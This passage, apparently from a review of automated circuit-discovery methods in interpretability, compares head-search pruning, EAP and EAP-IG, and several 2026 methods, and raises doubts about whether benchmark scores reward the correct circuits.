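In the last row, the faster search found a third as many heads as the full search, and those heads performed better, so recovering the same heads isn't always the right goal. On indirect objects, however, the faster search lost a large part of the behaviour, and the final step can't restore heads that pruning has discarded.

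Despite its name, the method returns a set of heads rather than paths. The performance test corrupts all heads outside the set but doesn't restrict how those within it communicate. Andersen and colleagues also exclude MLPs from the search, so the method is less suited to tasks that rely heavily on MLPs, such as recalling facts.

### New methods and doubts about the scores

Work from 2026 adds new methods but does not clearly change the ranking. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes EAP-IG as generally the strongest automated method on the benchmark. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. *Slaying the Hydra* scores sets of components together to account for backup components, which scoring one component at a time misses. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts thirteen discovery algorithms into one software library, which should make broader comparisons easier.

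In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank components without using corrupted prompts. They compute gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt, look for directions that the gradients share, and rank heads and MLP weights by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants. They still use corrupted activations to evaluate the ranking, by measuring how quickly performance changes when they corrupt the top components. This tests which components are necessary for the behaviour, whereas the benchmark tests which are sufficient to restore it, so the results don't show where the method would rank on the benchmark.

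A more basic doubt is whether the right circuits get high scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether an evaluation score can be higher for the worse of two circuits of the same size, using outputs from ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and another method, and models whose circuits are known in advance.
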